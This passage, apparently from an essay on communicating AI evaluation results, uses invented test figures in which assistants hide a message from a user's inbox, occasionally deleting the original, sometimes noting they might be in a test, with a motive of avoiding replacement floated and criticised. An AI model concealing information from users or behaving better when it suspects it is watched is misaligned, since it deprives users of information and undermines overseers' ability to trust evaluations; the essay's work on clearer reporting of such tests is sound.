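The report then compares the results with those of two other models, because people find it hard to judge a number they see alone:

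| Model | Runs in which it hid the message | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0–1.9% |
| Model A | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3–3.6% |
| Model A's predecessor | 24 of 200 | 12% | 8–17% |
| Model B | 100 of 200 | 50% | 43–57% |

A note below the table should explain that these results can't show whether Model A or Model C hides messages less often. It should also explain how the tester chose the models.

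Severity gets its own paragraph, because the seriousness of an event can change how probable readers think it is:

Both times Model A hid the message, it left the original in the user's inbox. Model B left the original there in 97 runs and deleted it in 3. A company that missed the message might have paid too much for software.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting the severity of failures as well as average performance, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. In the specimen, a reader who saw only the 50 percent rate would not know about the three deletions.

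The Princeton researchers also point out that a model that always fails at the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably. If Model B had hidden the message every time the user asked for a short summary and never otherwise, 50 percent would not describe its behavior in either case. The tester would need to give one count for requests for short summaries and another for all other requests.

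The next paragraph covers confidence:

> Model B hides this message far more often than Model A under these conditions. We have high confidence in this because the difference is 49 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 42 to 56. Both rates could be very different in other situations, but we can't estimate by how much because we tested only one scenario.

The finding and the confidence in it are in separate sentences, as US intelligence rules require.

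The last part is about what the result does not show, because readers may take a test rate for a deployment rate or for the probability of a disaster:

We do not know how often either model hides messages at real companies, or how likely either is to cause serious harm there. In 11 runs, Model A mentioned that it might be in a test, and Model B did so in 14. Either model could have recognized the test in other runs without mentioning it.

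### From test runs to a million tasks

A company deciding whether to use one of these assistants would also want to know how many hidden messages to expect. The report could add an estimate:

If 1 in 10,000 of a company's tasks involves such a message, a million tasks will include about 100 of them. At the test rates, Model A would hide about 1 and Model B about 50. This assumes that the models behave at work as they did in the test, which we have not checked.

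The estimate gives average numbers because the chance of at least one hidden message would make the models look much more alike.

Chance variation in the test matters fairly little here. Across the intervals, Model A would hide an average of 0.3 to 3.6 messages, and Model B 43 to 57. The figure of 1 in 10,000 could be much further off if the tester guessed it. At 1 in 1,000, Model A would hide about 10 messages and Model B about 500. The ratio between the models would stay the same, though, and a company could replace the guess with a count from its own email.

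The assumption about behavior at work is riskier because it could be wrong by a different amount for each model. Suppose Model A behaved well partly because it recognized the test, and would hide 5 percent of such messages at work. Suppose also that Model B treated the test as a story in which it was supposed to scheme, and would hide only 10 percent at work. The company would then have about 5 hidden messages with Model A and 10 with Model B, only twice as many.

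### A poor report of the same test

A less careful writer could describe the same invented results like this:

> **AI assistants hide messages to avoid being replaced**
>
> Both Model A and Model B hid information from users. This was rare for Model A, but Model B was 50 times worse. We have moderate confidence that the models pose a significant risk. The transcript below shows Model A hiding a message.

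Almost every part of it loses something:

| Wording | What readers lose |
|---|---|
| "AI assistants hide messages" | The difference between 1 and 50 percent, and the fact that this was a test |
| "to avoid being replaced" | The fact that the motive is a guess, since the tester never checked whether the models also hide messages about other products |
| "rare" | The actual rate, which readers would probably overestimate |
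| "50 times worse" | The two rates, and whether "worse" means more often or more harmful |
| "moderate confidence that the models pose a significant risk" | Whether harm is fairly unlikely or the evidence is fairly weak |
| A transcript from Model A only | The 198 runs in which Model A passed the message on |

Adding the two rates would fix much of what is wrong with the headline and make "rare" and "50 times worse" clear enough. An editor would still have to cut the guess about motive and ask the tester what the sentence about confidence meant.

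### Testing whether readers notice the difference

The specimen relies mostly on experiments about medicine, climate change and intelligence, so it might not work as well for AI. Researchers could find out with a randomized trial in which each person reads about one model. Chance would decide whether the model's rate is 1 or 50 percent, and which of six formats the person sees:

- a headline with no rate
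- a percentage
- a count out of 200
- a count with a phrase such as "almost always passed the message on"
- a count with an icon array
- a count with another model's result

With the first format, everyone would read the same words whichever rate applied. Those participants would show what complete flattening looks like.

Everyone would then estimate how many times the model would hide the message in 1,000 more runs of the same test. They would also choose whether to let the assistant handle their company's email alone, with a person checking its work, or not at all. The researchers could ask both questions again a week later, when many people may have forgotten the number and remember only the gist.

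The main measure would be how far the answers differ between people who read about the 1 percent rate and people who read about the 50 percent rate. Measuring only how worried people are would give a misleading picture, as these invented results for three formats show:

| Format | Would not use the model at 1% | Would not use the model at 50% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
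| Y | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Z | 15% | 65% | 50 points |

People react almost the same way to both rates under Format X, which alarms them, and Format Y, which reassures them. They treat the two models differently only under Format Z.

A cautious person could reasonably reject both models, so the choice about using the assistant has no correct answer. Random assignment makes the groups about equally cautious on average, so a large difference between them would have to come from the rate. Researchers should also check the estimates against the correct answers, about 10 and 500 in 1,000 runs, because a format that led people to guess 0 and 900 would exaggerate the difference.

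The trial would need several thousand people, because it compares differences between groups instead of single averages. If about half of each group would reject the model, the number of people needed per group is roughly:

n = (2.8 / d)²

Here d is the smallest gap between two formats' differences that the researchers want to detect. The 2.8 gives them an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size, with a 5 percent risk of finding a gap when there is none. For a gap of 15 percentage points, d is 0.15 and n is about 350 people per group. Six formats and two rates make 12 groups, or about 4,200 people. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 9,400.

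If some formats worked well, a second trial could use rates of 1 and 4 percent, which readers would probably find much harder to tell apart.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a survey with a partly similar design. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about the use of generative AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read only about the use or also about a failure. Those who read about a failure judged how likely something similar was in the real world. The researchers varied whether people read about the failure, but not how often it happened. Adding "in 2 of 200 test runs" to some of the failure descriptions and "in 100 of 200" to others would make the survey a test of flattening.

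Reuel and colleagues could run such a trial with the summary mode of their tool. They interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, whose feedback was generally positive, and they plan a more systematic study of how well the tool works for its users. That study would need to measure readers' decisions as well as their opinions of the summaries, because someone can find a report clear and helpful and still make the same decision at 1 percent as at 50 percent.
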